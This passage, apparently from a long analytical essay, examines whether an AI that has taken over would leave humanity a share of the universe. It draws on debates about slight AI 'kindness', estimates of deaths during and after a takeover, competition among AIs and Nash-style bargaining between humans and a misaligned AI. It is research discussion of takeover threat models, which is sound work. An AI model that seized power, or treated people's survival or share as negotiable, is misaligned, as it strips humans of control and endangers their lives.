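The alternatives also have serious problems. A linear view implies that we should give up a guaranteed paradise for a tiny chance of a sufficiently larger one. The symposium participant who found this unacceptable admitted that views with diminishing value are also seriously flawed, and had no positive theory to offer. It is reasonable to reject the difference-making view because of stochastic dominance, but rejecting every view with a serious flaw would eliminate its rivals too.

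### Wants that fill up and wants that do not

People's own preferences may seem to offer better evidence that a small share is enough. Someone who already has a comfortable house, good health and plenty of free time gains little from another million dollars. But a person can want other things that never fill up, and economists represent this combination with quasilinear preferences:

**U = f(x) + g(y)**

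U is the person's overall satisfaction. The term f(x) is what they get from spending x on themselves, and it grows more slowly as x increases. The term g(y) is what they get from spending y on something else, such as a moral cause, and it is approximately linear.

Suppose f(x) is the natural logarithm of x and g(y) is y divided by a million, with both amounts in dollars per year. The person spends on themselves until another dollar would add as much value if given to the cause. This happens when 1/x equals one millionth, so x is $1 million. Someone with less than that gives nothing, someone with $10 million gives 90% of it, and someone with $1 billion gives 99.9%. So even a person with a weak moral preference would give most of a very large fortune to the cause.

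Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) checks this reasoning against the behavior of billionaires. Together they own about $16 trillion, so if their investments return 5% a year after inflation, they could spend $800 billion annually without reducing their wealth. They give about $50 billion a year to philanthropy, roughly 6% of that income. Bostrom and colleagues, using older figures, put the average rate of giving among the ten richest Americans at about 10%. Both rates are far below what the simple model predicts for people with any moral preference that is never fully satisfied.

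This is a weak test. The 5% return is an assumption, and the calculation doesn't distinguish billionaires who reinvest money to give it away later from those who never intend to give it away. Most billionaires could not spend their whole investment income on personal comfort, so the other 94% isn't evidence that their personal wants are still growing. It suggests that many very rich people have some other use for money that doesn't reach a limit, such as owning or controlling more.

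Forethought gives examples of such wants on a cosmic scale. A person might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves. Others might collect galaxies or build shrines to themselves. Competition can have the same effect even if each person's wants are limited. Someone who wants to be the richest person is satisfied once they are, but Forethought points out that if many people want this, no amount of wealth can satisfy them all. People with moral wants might also spend whole galaxies on temples to the wrong god.

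If a person with quasilinear preferences received 1% of the galaxies instead of all of them, they would lose almost nothing from f and 99% from g. Because g is much larger than f at that scale, they would lose nearly all of the value, judged by their own preferences. Yet the same person might feel completely satisfied with a single planet if they thought only about how they wanted to live.

This conflicts with the common-sense reaction to the gamble. Someone whose moral wants are linear should give up common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of a large enough civilization. People who would refuse the gamble however large the civilization either don't have linear moral wants or don't apply them to distant galaxies. The argument that moral spending will eventually dominate and the intuition that one solar system is enough can't both be true of one consistent person.

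### Does a billionth copy add anything?

On each view so far, people can always use more resources to make more of the same good. Another participant in the symposium asked whether many identical lives are as valuable as many different ones. If they aren't, a limited number of people might account for most of the achievable value. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill, develops this idea into a theory.

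MacAskill compares two worlds with the same vast population. People in the first lead excellent lives that differ in almost every respect, while everyone in the second is an exact copy of the best-off person in the first. The second world has higher total and average wellbeing and perfect equality, so most standard theories rank it higher. But it seems impoverished to MacAskill, and he thinks the usual explanations, such as the usefulness of variety for learning, don't fully account for this reaction.

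His theory arranges all possible kinds of experience on a landscape, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience adds intensity to its own location and the area around it, in proportion to its wellbeing. The value at each location rises with intensity but eventually levels off. A world's positive value is the sum of these values across the landscape. The first few experiences of a new kind therefore add much more than near-duplicates of experiences that are already abundant.

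In a toy version of the theory, the landscape is a three-by-three grid of cells, and a cell with intensity x has a value of x/(x + 1), which is always below 1. An experience can affect its own cell and the neighboring ones. Copies of a single life can reach at most six cells, so their total value stays below 6 however many copies there are. A varied population can reach all nine cells and approach a value of 9. In the full theory, MacAskill expects one kind of experience to reach only a tiny part of the landscape.

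The toy function also shows what the theory implies for a small share. Suppose there are N equally important kinds of experience that don't affect one another, and each reaches half its possible value after h good experiences. Suppose too that the whole universe could support R experiences. If people spread their share s evenly over all the kinds, each receives sR/N experiences. As a fraction of the maximum, the value of the world is then

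**V = s/(s + k), where k = N·h/R**

This is the same curve as before, but k is now the number of good experiences needed to half-fill the landscape, divided by the number the universe could support. A small share is enough to secure most of the value if half-filling the landscape takes far fewer good experiences than the universe could support.

Nobody knows whether a small share of resources would secure most of the value. MacAskill suggests that coming close to the maximum might take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. In a separate illustration, he supposes that a single kind might need trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to get halfway to its limit. Multiplying 10²⁴ kinds by 10³⁶ copies of each gives 10⁶⁰ copies. Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate that the reachable universe could support around 10⁵⁸ digital human minds or more. If each copy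 is a whole life, 10⁶⁰ is about 100 times that estimate (k ≈ 100), and 1% of the galaxies would give only about 1% of the value that the whole universe could provide.

MacAskill leans toward counting experiences instead of lives. If a life contains a billion separate experiences, the universe could support 10⁶⁷ of them, k falls to 10⁻⁷, and a 1% share would secure 99.999% of the value. These inputs are illustrative, not measured, but they show that the theory can behave like either a linear or a satiable view. It is approximately linear for small or varied populations, and limits matter only when near-duplicates are abundant.

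The Saturation View also changes the earlier argument about aliens. On bounded total utilitarianism, any large alien population makes humanity's contribution nearly linear. On the Saturation View, aliens have this effect only if their experiences resemble ours. If they occupy other parts of the landscape, humanity's part can still fill up, so a small share can secure most of the value we could add. But in an infinite universe, aliens may already have filled every part. On the simplest version of the theory, nothing we did could then improve the world. MacAskill leans toward a more complicated version in which additional good experiences still make an infinitely small improvement.

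On the Saturation View, we can't value the parts of a split universe separately and then add them. If an AI filled its half with copies of one blissful experience, a hedonist with a linear view would count each copy in full. On the Saturation View, further copies would soon add almost nothing, while a varied civilization in a much smaller territory could add a great deal. If the AI's half instead contained many good lives like those in the human half, each half would reduce the value the other added. The theory is still a draft, and MacAskill regards its treatment of very bad worlds as its greatest weakness.

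### Averaging across moral views

Someone who isn't sure which view is correct might average the scores each view gives. Forethought does this for common-sense utopia, giving each of three views a probability of one third. The scores of 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8 average about 0.533, so common-sense utopia barely counts as mostly-great.

The average depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, as do the weights on an AI's goals. Setting extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 for every view assumes that the difference between them matters equally on every view. One could instead assume that the views agree on the value of the first small improvements to an empty universe. The best feasible future would then be worth far more on a linear view, where further improvements keep adding value at the same rate, than on views where they add less and less.

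The choice matters enormously when the share is small. The table gives equal weight to a linear view and a satiable view with k = 10⁻¹¹. In each column, the best feasible future has an average value of 1.

| Share | If the views agree on the value of the best feasible future | If they agree on the first small improvements |
|---|---|---|
| The Milky Way | 0.42 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1% | 0.505 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.5 |

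On the first scale, even a single galaxy secures a large part of the value. On the second, the linear view almost entirely determines the answer, even though the person thinks the satiable view is just as likely.

Forethought rejects the first scale because it makes moral priorities depend strangely on astronomy. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the universe we could affect is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. If the best feasible future must always be worth 1, that discovery means any fixed improvement has less than a billionth of its previous weight on a linear view. The linear view gives the most weight to size, so learning that there is more to gain should not make it irrelevant.

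One alternative is to give every view the same variance, so that each view's values are equally spread out across possible futures. Another is to build a common scale from cases where pairs of views seem to agree. Forethought compares these methods using two options. The safer option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a eutopia, meaning a near-best future, and a 5% chance of extinction. The more ambitious option has a 70% chance of a eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. Having the views agree on the best future strongly favors the safer option. Equal variance only slightly favors it, and comparing views in pairs strongly favors the ambitious option.

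Forethought concludes that people should give more weight to linear views when comparing futures that are all better than extinction. But letting the highest-stakes views dominate can go too far. Forethought considers views on which the best use of resources is a thousand, a hundred thousand or ten billion times better than ordinary uses. If someone's confidence in these views falls more slowly than the stakes rise, each more extreme view outweighs the one before it, and the expected value grows without limit. A person who defers to the linear view because of its high stakes needs a reason not to defer to these more extreme views too.

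The compromise mentioned earlier leaves humans 0.01% of all resources. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) estimate that it would be about 99.99% as good as possible for a total utilitarian, and perhaps more than 90% as good as receiving everything for people with ordinary human concerns. If both estimates are right, any weighted average of the two is above 90%. This works because the small share goes to the people whose concerns can be largely satisfied with limited resources. If the shares were reversed, the utilitarian would get only 0.01% of the possible value, while the others would gain less than 10 percentage points by the same estimates.

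## Would an AI that cares slightly about people leave them a share?

Shulman and Bostrom's compromise would leave people 0.01% of all resources, but an AI that had already taken over would leave them something only if it wanted to. In 2023, Paul Christiano and Nate Soares argued online about whether a very slight concern for people would be enough to make it do so. Christiano, who helped develop the practice of training AI on human feedback, thought it might well be. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that an AI would have the right kind of concern.

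### A trillionth for those who already exist

Christiano thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, and that handing the universe over to AI would probably be a mistake even if nobody died. He objected to Soares and Yudkowsky's near-certainty that everyone would die.

He used "kindness" to mean wanting existing weaker agents to get what they want, and spending some fraction of one's resources on it. He believed humans would collectively spend far more than a millionth of their resources this way. Soares and Yudkowsky seemed to him about 90% sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth, which is a million times less than humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed.

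One example is weak evidence, and a skeptic can say that people have picked one of their own quirks and asked whether other minds share it. Christiano agreed that this would be a fair complaint about art, but argued that any species that builds a powerful AI has reason to ask whether the AI will spare it, so people did not choose the question because they are kind. He also thought training would put almost no pressure against so small a preference, since a trillionth of an agent's resources hardly affects how well it performs. And if an AI has many loosely related preferences, as humans do, there are more chances for one of them to be kind.

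Yudkowsky attributed human kindness to a series of accidents, such as our ancestors' need to trade favors and their inability to track exactly who was related to whom. Christiano replied that if many separate accidents add up to kindness, humans are unlikely to be an extreme case, because independent contributions tend to average out. AIs that learn to imitate and please people have accidents of their own. He found one opposing argument compelling, which is that evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were not very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. But he thought this would remove kindness only if kindness was a disadvantage in training.

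Soares accepted that existing people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences "in precisely the right way". He doubted that an AI would do it in precisely that way. It might grant people's wishes, for example, and only the most careful people would survive what they wished for. It would also have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences includes letting the baby grow up.

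He also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He guessed that if we met a young alien civilization, we would sooner teach it the meaning of friendship than fulfill its existing desires. He might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that eventually taught them friendship too. An agent can therefore leave a preference entirely unsatisfied if its other values favor something close to what the preference is for.

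Christiano answered that when ordinary people try to help someone and the person hates the help, they try something else. He said they respect autonomy without a full theory of what the other would want on reflection. Another participant added that anyone afraid of ruining the aliens could leave them alone. Soares was more worried about help that its recipients accept at every step but that leads them somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Still, the exchange moved him somewhat toward expecting an AI to keep people around and warp them instead of killing them.

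Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where they were arguing, questioned whether an AI's slight concern for people would last. An AI that valued humanlike minds might decide, on reflection, that it had no reason to favor the people alive now over more appealing minds it could create.

### What a trillionth would buy

Arguments about slight care often fail to distinguish four outcomes: people survive, they live well, they control their share, and the future reaches much of its potential. A trillionth of the universe would affect each one differently. It is a lot by human standards. With 10²² stars within reach, it comes to ten billion stars, more than one for each person alive.

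| Outcome | Would a trillionth secure it? |
|---|---|
| People survive | Probably as digital copies, perhaps in the flesh, if the AI has already won |
| People live well | There is plenty to live on, but it depends on the kind of care |
| People control their share | No, and neither would a larger share by itself |
| The future reaches much of its potential | On a linear view, one trillionth of it; on some satiable views, nearly all |

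The entry on survival relies on Ryan Greenblatt's estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025). He thinks that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources. Keeping people alive in shelters while the AI used up the planet would take less, and keeping them only as uploads (digital copies of their minds) might take about a trillionth, though many people would regard being uploaded as dying. Christiano thought a billionth would be enough that nobody would have to die.

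Control differs from the other goods because more resources don't supply it. People could own ten billion stars and still depend on the AI to let them keep them. A commenter on one of Yudkowsky's essays asked how humans would respect the property rights of dogs, and saw no way to confirm that a dog had not been cheated in a sale. An AI far cleverer than people might have the same difficulty confirming that it had treated them fairly, even if it meant well.

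Satiable views differ on how much of the future's potential a tiny share would secure. If value reaches half its maximum at a share of 10⁻¹¹, a trillionth secures about 9% of the maximum, and a billionth secures 99%.

### Sunlight for $77

Yudkowsky has a well-known piece of arithmetic about small shares. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he imagines an AI that encloses the Sun in a shell of solar collectors. Earth has a radius R of about 6,400 kilometers and lies at a distance d of about 150 million kilometers, so the fraction of sunlight that reaches it is

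**πR² / (4πd²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰**

By leaving a gap for Earth, the AI would give up this fraction of its income. The same fraction of French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault would hardly miss $77, but that alone won't make him send it to you.

Yudkowsky's argument works against the people he was answering, who believe that the size of the solar system makes us safe whatever an AI wants. An AI with no interest in people does slightly better by closing the gap that lets sunlight reach Earth. If it did want to keep them alive, the size of the solar system would barely matter, because eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a few millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

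The argument doesn't settle Christiano's case, in which the AI has a slight interest in people. Commenters pointed out that Arnault is an awkward example, since he has given roughly $100 million to charity. That share of his fortune is more than a million times the share the AI would have to give up. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that Arnault gives to causes he has chosen, which don't include you.

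Arnault also has a reason to refuse that might not apply to an AI. Sending $77 to everyone in the world would cost him over $600 billion, more than three times what he owns, whereas an AI would have only one Earth to spare. A skeptic replied with an imaginary speech in which a future AI says that every earlier AI model has as good a claim to a share as humanity does, and that humans set aside very little land for other primates.

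The requests also differ. If Arnault ignores you, you keep what you had, but Earth already has its sunlight and the AI would have to take it away. Someone indifferent to you might still not knock down your house for $77 worth of bricks. Most people think destroying something is worse than declining to provide it, and their laws reflect this. This difference weakens the analogy, but it protects people only if the AI also recognizes it, and an agent that ranks only final arrangements of matter does not. Humans have often failed to recognize it when draining marshes where frogs lived.

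One could also hope for an AI that never wants all the sunlight. Yudkowsky thinks commercial pressure works against this, because a company whose AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody would consider it a failure and build another. He cites the chess program Stockfish, which contests every pawn. A commenter offered the Go program AlphaGo as a counterexample. AlphaGo maximizes its chance of winning rather than its margin, so it gives away points late in a game it is sure to win. A very capable system can therefore leave something for others, but only if it has a goal it can finish.

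### Slight care and a slight share

Greenblatt thinks the AI would lose more from delay than from leaving people sunlight, because it would have to slow a huge industrial expansion while it moved them to safety. He guesses that this would take less than a month. Vladimir Nesov, another participant in these debates, estimates that the expansion of the universe carries one more galaxy out of reach every few years. If it is one every three years, the AI would lose about a thirty-sixth of a galaxy in a month. That is about 14 billion stars, or 1.4 trillionths of the total of 20 billion galaxies.

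Which of these figures matters depends on how the AI cares. If it sets aside a few trillionths of whatever it has, it can accept the delay. If it adds up linear goals, it compares the value it places on eight billion people with the value of everything it could make from 14 billion stars, and a slight preference for keeping the people is outweighed. One of Greenblatt's critics raised this second case as an objection.

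Greenblatt replied that he meant the kind of care that does make such sacrifices, and that it is quite natural. He said that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He seems right about people, and the example shows that a mind can have this sort of concern. It doesn't show that training would produce it in an AI, and Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would be kind enough to want to keep humans alive at roughly 50%.

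### Care of the wrong kind

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the question in 2025, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their answer to *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* begins "Not in the way that matters." They reject the idea that an AI acting nicely 95% of the time must be 95% nice and will therefore give people a respectable share. They argue that putting some human values into an AI is not the same as putting in all of them at a low weight.

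For the sake of argument, they imagine an AI that picks up "free people getting what they want" as one preference among billions and spends a billionth of the universe on it. The AI's other preferences would still affect how it spent that billionth. People who love nature would probably change it if they could, for instance by anesthetizing animals that larvae eat alive. Similarly, an AI that liked having humans around might change them.

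"Cares slightly about people" has many readings. An AI might grant every wish, including someone's wish for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the moral standards of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count all animals nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes. It might copy everyone into a simulation and leave them alone, letting whoever first gained control of the simulation rule it until the stars died out.

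Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations rather than predictions. People survive in several of them, so they are stronger evidence against people living well or keeping control than against people surviving. A long list of bad readings also doesn't show that a good one is improbable, since any request can be misread in countless ways and listeners usually avoid doing so. An AI trained on human writing would know what people mean by freedom.

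The point about distortion is harder to answer because it applies even to an AI that understands people perfectly. If slightly different people would suit the AI's other preferences better without requiring more resources, it needs a reason to keep the people who already exist. A fondness for humans in general would not give it one, but Christiano's kindness would, because it concerns what those particular people want.

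Yudkowsky and Soares think it is possible to give an AI the intended goal. Developers would not have to list every human desire with its correct weight if they could direct an AI at whatever people are trying to do. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that humanity could solve this one day, though not with present methods or in a hurry. They also say that keeping happy humans in a terrarium would still be a tragedy, because people could have spread throughout the stars.

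### Rules instead of shared goals

Carlsmith published a critique of the book in 2025, shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic. He accepts that value is fragile when an AI optimizes the long-term future extremely hard, but he denies that a safe AI needs exactly the right goals. In his view, it needs to refuse to seize power when it has the chance, and it can do so because of motives about actions rather than outcomes. For example, someone who won't lie checks whether their own statement is a lie, without working out which policy would minimize lying over the history of the universe.

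Motives like these can tolerate more error. Image classifiers misclassify doctored pictures that would fool no human, but are still reliable enough for many practical uses. Similarly, an AI's notion of obedience might be strange in some cases but still rule out a coup in every situation it actually faces.

Carlsmith also disputes the book's claim that an AI with a huge mix of preferences will have at least one that nothing can satisfy, and so will always want more matter and energy. He replies that an AI could want more without choosing to take it, because its aversion to the necessary acts, or to the consequences of failing, could outweigh the gain. The book's conclusion follows only if taking over has almost no downside for the AI.

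This suggests a protection for Earth's sunlight that doesn't depend on generosity. An AI that refuses to take what belongs to others would leave people their sunlight whether or not it thought they were worth 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its income. A rule against taking protects only what people already have, so it would not by itself give them any galaxies. But Carlsmith aims for an AI that follows instructions, and people with such an AI could decide for themselves what to do with the galaxies.

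He is most optimistic about AIs of intermediate ability, whose options people can still restrict. A stronger AI might find a way to gain power that its rules don't forbid. He agrees that relying on alien motives in smarter-than-human systems seems extremely dangerous.

### Competition among AIs

A slight concern for human welfare might also disappear before it does any good. If many AIs compete for resources and build their own successors, the ones that grab resources fastest will dominate. Caring about people doesn't help an AI compete, and one participant in the debate argued that very weak concern is especially likely to disappear.

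How quickly this happens depends on whether an AI gives up resources steadily or pauses at the beginning. A line of AIs that gave up a trillionth of its resources each generation would be only a billionth smaller after a thousand generations than a line that didn't. A pause at the beginning matters far more. Suppose two AIs are the same size and each doubles its industry every month. If one stops for a month to move people into shelters, it ends up with a third of their combined resources instead of half, even though the delay barely reduces the combined total in the long run.

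Redwood Research lists a race like this as one of the situations in which slight concern for people would fail to protect them. Christiano has called conflict between AIs the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. AIs that could make reliable agreements would avoid the problem by pausing together. A patient AI could also compete ruthlessly at first and act on its other values once it was secure. It might scan people's brains early and revive them later, but their bodies would be gone by then.

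### A comfortable life on very little

Nesov expects people to survive with a tiny share and never get more. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), he observes that humans mostly mistreat animals when they profit from it, as in factory farming, and let species die out when saving them is expensive or hard to coordinate. He argues that a mature superintelligence would have no use for people and could easily look after them, so if it kept them at all, it would have little reason to treat them badly. It would need no more goodwill than humans would show a newly discovered civilization of intelligent octopuses if they could let it flourish by giving up very little.

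On this view, people lose room to grow. A small share of matter supports only so much computation, so no human mind could ever match the AIs in charge. In the very distant future, as resources run out everywhere, a small share would also limit how long people and their civilizations could last.

In discussion, Nesov put the probability of extinction at perhaps 20% and the probability that humans get a substantial share of the universe at perhaps 2%. He gave another 1% to futures that distort humanity in ways people would reject, which leaves 77% for comfortable disempowerment. These estimates assume that AIs care at least minimally about people, which Nesov thinks is plausible because AIs are trained on human writing.

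A commenter objected that the forecast requires AIs to care about people within a narrow range, since people would die out if AIs cared slightly less and would have real power if AIs cared slightly more. But that range may be wide. Shares of one trillionth and 1% differ by a factor of ten billion, and either would leave people comfortable and AIs in charge.

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025) describes a worse baseline, in which people keep handing AIs more power even if developers learn to make AIs do what their users want. Eventually AIs control the future and a growing share of its resources, and humans are then unlikely to survive for long. No AI in this scenario has to decide whether to spare humanity, so a slight preference for sparing it might never affect the outcome.

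### How likely is survival after a takeover?

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people alive would die in expectation, and the chance of extinction would be about 25%. He describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. His definition of death includes uploading people who would object to it and changing someone into a very different person without informed consent.

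Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and he attributes more of this to possible trade with other civilizations than to kindness. Such a motive might still not save people if an AI is impatient, is in a race, or never gets around to so small a priority, just as human organizations rarely get around to theirs. He therefore puts the chance that a small motive exists and is enough at about 70%. After further adjustments, he estimates a 15% chance that industrial expansion causes extinction. He adds about 4 percentage points for AIs that actively want to kill people or remake them.

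Slight care protects people mainly from an AI that has already won, so much of the remaining danger comes from the takeover itself. An AI that isn't sure of winning may find mass killing useful, and caring enough to give people a trillionth of its resources won't restrain it when it could lose everything. Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about a quarter of people if expansion doesn't cause extinction.

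John Clark Levin, replying in 2026, estimated expected deaths after an AI takeover at about 89% of humanity. He thinks very few scenarios end with about half of humanity dead, because people would not wait quietly while the oceans boiled. They would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, power grids and armies would keep deaths low until they failed, and then deaths would rise steeply. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He adds that today's AIs usually defy people when they are confused or malicious, not after weighing pros and cons, so a calculation about trillionths may be the wrong model.

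The comparison with airliners explains why middling outcomes might be rare, but not which extreme is more likely. Levin's argument that the worse extreme is more likely depends on human resistance, which would matter most to an AI only slightly stronger than humanity. Greenblatt had argued earlier that human coups usually kill a small part of the population, and that an AI might do better by building up power gradually.

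One reader of Greenblatt's notes put the chance that training would give an AI the right preferences at only about 1% in worlds where AIs take over. The reader reasoned that developers who could make an AI really care about people would probably have prevented the takeover too. This is a strong argument against expecting kindness by design, but a weaker one against kindness that arises by accident, as it did when humans evolved.

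## How would bargaining divide the resources, and what does trade add?

An AI that doesn't care about people might still leave them a share of the universe if it got something in return, such as their help or an end to their resistance. The size would depend on what each side could get without a deal and how much it would take to satisfy it.

### Two bargaining rules

In *The Bargaining Problem*, John Nash (1950) worked out which agreement two people should reach when both can gain by cooperating. He assumed that they are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences.

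Nash measured each person's gain from the disagreement point, which is what each of them gets if bargaining fails. He then set three conditions. No other agreement may be better for both people. If their positions are symmetrical, they must gain equally. And if they would choose an agreement from a long list of options, they must still choose it after someone removes some of the others. Only one rule meets these conditions regardless of the scale used for each person's utility. It picks the agreement that maximizes

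**(a − a₀) · (b − b₀)**

Here a and b are the two sides' utilities under the agreement, and a₀ and b₀ are their utilities at the disagreement point. The scale used for either side's utility doesn't affect which agreement is chosen. Counting each unit of one side's utility as 100 multiplies every product by 100, so the same agreement still has the largest product. When an AI instead adds up weighted goals, the choice of scale can determine the result.

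Suppose side A bargains for the intended goal and side B for the proxy. A receives a fraction x of all resources and B receives the rest. If each side's utility is linear in its resources and both would get nothing without a deal, the product of their gains is x(1 − x), which is largest at x = 1/2.

Now suppose A needs only a fraction k = 0.001 of the resources. Its utility rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x increases to k and then stays at 1. The product grows until x reaches k. Beyond that, A gains nothing from a larger share and B loses, so Nash's rule sets x = k, which gives A everything it wants and leaves B with 99.9% of the resources.

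Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, reached a different rule by dropping the condition about removed options. They required instead that if new possibilities let one side get more at every level of the other's gain, that side must not end up worse off. Their rule gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could gain from any deal the other would accept. In the example, that means x/k = 1 − x, so

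**x = k/(1 + k)**

When k is 0.001, Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule give nearly the same result, and each side gets about 99.9% of its maximum. The rules differ more when A needs half of the resources. Nash's rule then gives A that half, which satisfies it completely, while B gets only half of its maximum. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives A a third of the resources, and each side gets two-thirds of its maximum. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* points out that the two rules agree if both sides have linear utility.

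A's wants may not stop so abruptly. If its utility follows the curve x/(x + k), which never levels off, Nash's rule gives it a share of roughly √k when k is small. With k at 10⁻¹¹, A would get half its maximum utility from a fifth of a galaxy, but it would receive about three millionths of the resources, or 63,000 galaxies.

All these results depend on what the bargainers want, which may differ from the moral view of someone judging the outcome. If people bargain as though 0.1% of the universe were enough, they will get roughly that. Someone with a linear view would then value the future at 0.001 at most, if the proxy's share is worth nothing.

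### What each side could get alone

An advanced AI might be able to take nearly everything without anyone's agreement. Suppose B could secure 1 − δ of the resources without a deal, where δ is the fraction it would lose through fighting or the lack of A's help, and A would get nothing. B's gain from a deal is then δ − x, and Nash's rule gives

**x = min(k, δ/2)**

| What B would lose without a deal, δ | A's share if A is linear | A's share if 0.1% is enough | How far that share satisfies A's limited wants |
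|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 0.1% | fully |
| 10% | 5% | 0.1% | fully |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | fully |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.005% | 5% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | not at all |

A side with modest wants gets everything it wants even if it has little to offer, but it gets nothing if it has nothing to offer. After a completed takeover, people would probably have nothing to offer and would depend on the AI's generosity. Any bargain would have to be made before the takeover and still hold afterward.

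A side that would probably lose a fight can still have something to offer. Suppose 0.1% of the resources would satisfy A. Without a deal, A and B would fight over everything, destroying nothing, and A would have a 1% chance of winning. B would then expect 99% of the resources, but it could give A 0.1% and be sure of 99.9%. Under Nash's rule they make this deal, and A's chance of being satisfied rises from 1% to 100%. If A's value is instead linear in resources, A gets 1%, the same as it would expect from fighting. If the fight would also destroy a fifth of the resources, a linear A gets about 11%, which is the 0.8% it would expect from fighting plus 10%, half of what the deal saves.

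Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, likewise expects rivals to settle near each side's chance of winning. He notes that such bargains reflect power rather than fairness, however much people would like everyone to have an equal say. Nash's assumption of equal bargaining skill gives a different kind of equality, between bargaining parties, which can produce odd results. For example, if B split into 99 linear agents that bargained separately, and nobody had a fallback, the many-party version of Nash's rule would cut a linear A's share from 50% to 1%.

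### Moral trade

So far, the two sides have divided a single uniform resource. They can do better if they value different things. In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. The pen is worth 10 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so moving it to Bill creates a large gain, and the items Bill gives in return help share that gain with Jack.

In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord extends this idea to trades that are possible because people's moral views differ. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries most about animals, and Paul cares about global poverty but eats meat. She agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he gives up meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they consider much more important.

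Even opponents can trade. Ord imagines that Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Their donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to send both to Oxfam, a charity they both support. The trade can work even if each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's. Each then values the two political donations together at $500 to their own campaign, and prefers giving $2,000 to Oxfam if a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their campaign.

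Forethought's William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse apply moral trade to the whole accessible universe. In their example, most people hold common-sense views, and a common-sense utopia would almost fully satisfy them. A smaller group holds a total utilitarian view. The majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other accessible galaxy, so each group gets a future nearly as good as possible by its own standards.

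The utilitarians could reach this arrangement from a weak position. Suppose they own 1% of every galaxy, and the majority, which values only the Milky Way, owns the other 99%. The utilitarians offer their 1% of the Milky Way for the majority's 99% of everything else. The majority's share of what it values rises from 99% to 100%, and the utilitarians' share of the universe rises from 1% to almost 100%. This depends on the majority having no use for distant galaxies. If some of its members always wanted more resources, the majority would demand much more in return.

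According to Forethought, people often trade because they expect different things to happen, and superintelligent advice might remove that reason. Other reasons would remain. Some groups might want rocky planets or places near home, while others might not care where their resources are. Groups might also differ in how soon they want benefits and how willing they are to risk finding that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. MacAskill and Moorhouse are mostly considering bargaining before people settle space widely, so the parties would exchange claims and options on galaxies that nobody has reached yet.

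### Uses that serve two views

Trade can also change what happens inside each side's territory. Forethought calls two views resource-compatible if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. For example, if one group values only bliss and another mainly wisdom, they could build a society of beings who are both blissful and wise, even though the society each group considers best might be mostly worthless to the other.

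Such a deal can raise r, the value-efficiency of the proxy's share in the formula for W. Suppose A is linear, holds 1% of the resources and uses them perfectly, while B uses the other 99% for machines that feel nothing. Without a deal, W is 0.01. B could give its machines lives that A considers 30% as good as the best use, but its output would fall by 0.4%. If A gives B half of its share in exchange, B's output rises from 0.990 to about 0.991. A gets 0.005 from the share it keeps and almost 0.299 from B's, so W rises to about 0.30, thirty times its value without the deal.

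The figures in this example are invented, and the 30% matters most. If the machines' lives were only 0.3% as good as the best use, W would fall to about 0.008, and A should refuse the deal. Low figures are more likely if value-efficiency has a fat tail, as Forethought suspects, because a small change to B's machines would then rarely bring them close to A's best use.

### Why two linear views gain little

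Tomasik gives an example in which both sides expect to do better by compromising than by fighting. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to end suffering in the wild. The two groups are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do nearly any intellectual task. Each has an even chance of winning, so if victory is worth 100 and defeat is worth 0, each expects 50. They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as many insects, and to replace some of the remaining animals with robots or simulations that do not suffer. Tomasik supposes that this might be worth about 60 to each side.

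Both sides gain from trade because each cares about some things more than others and can give up the less important ones. Two sides that value the same uniform resource linearly have no such priorities, so whatever one gains from changing the division, the other loses. Each also values an even chance of getting everything the same as a guaranteed half. A deal can still save them the damage of a fight, but it creates no other surplus.

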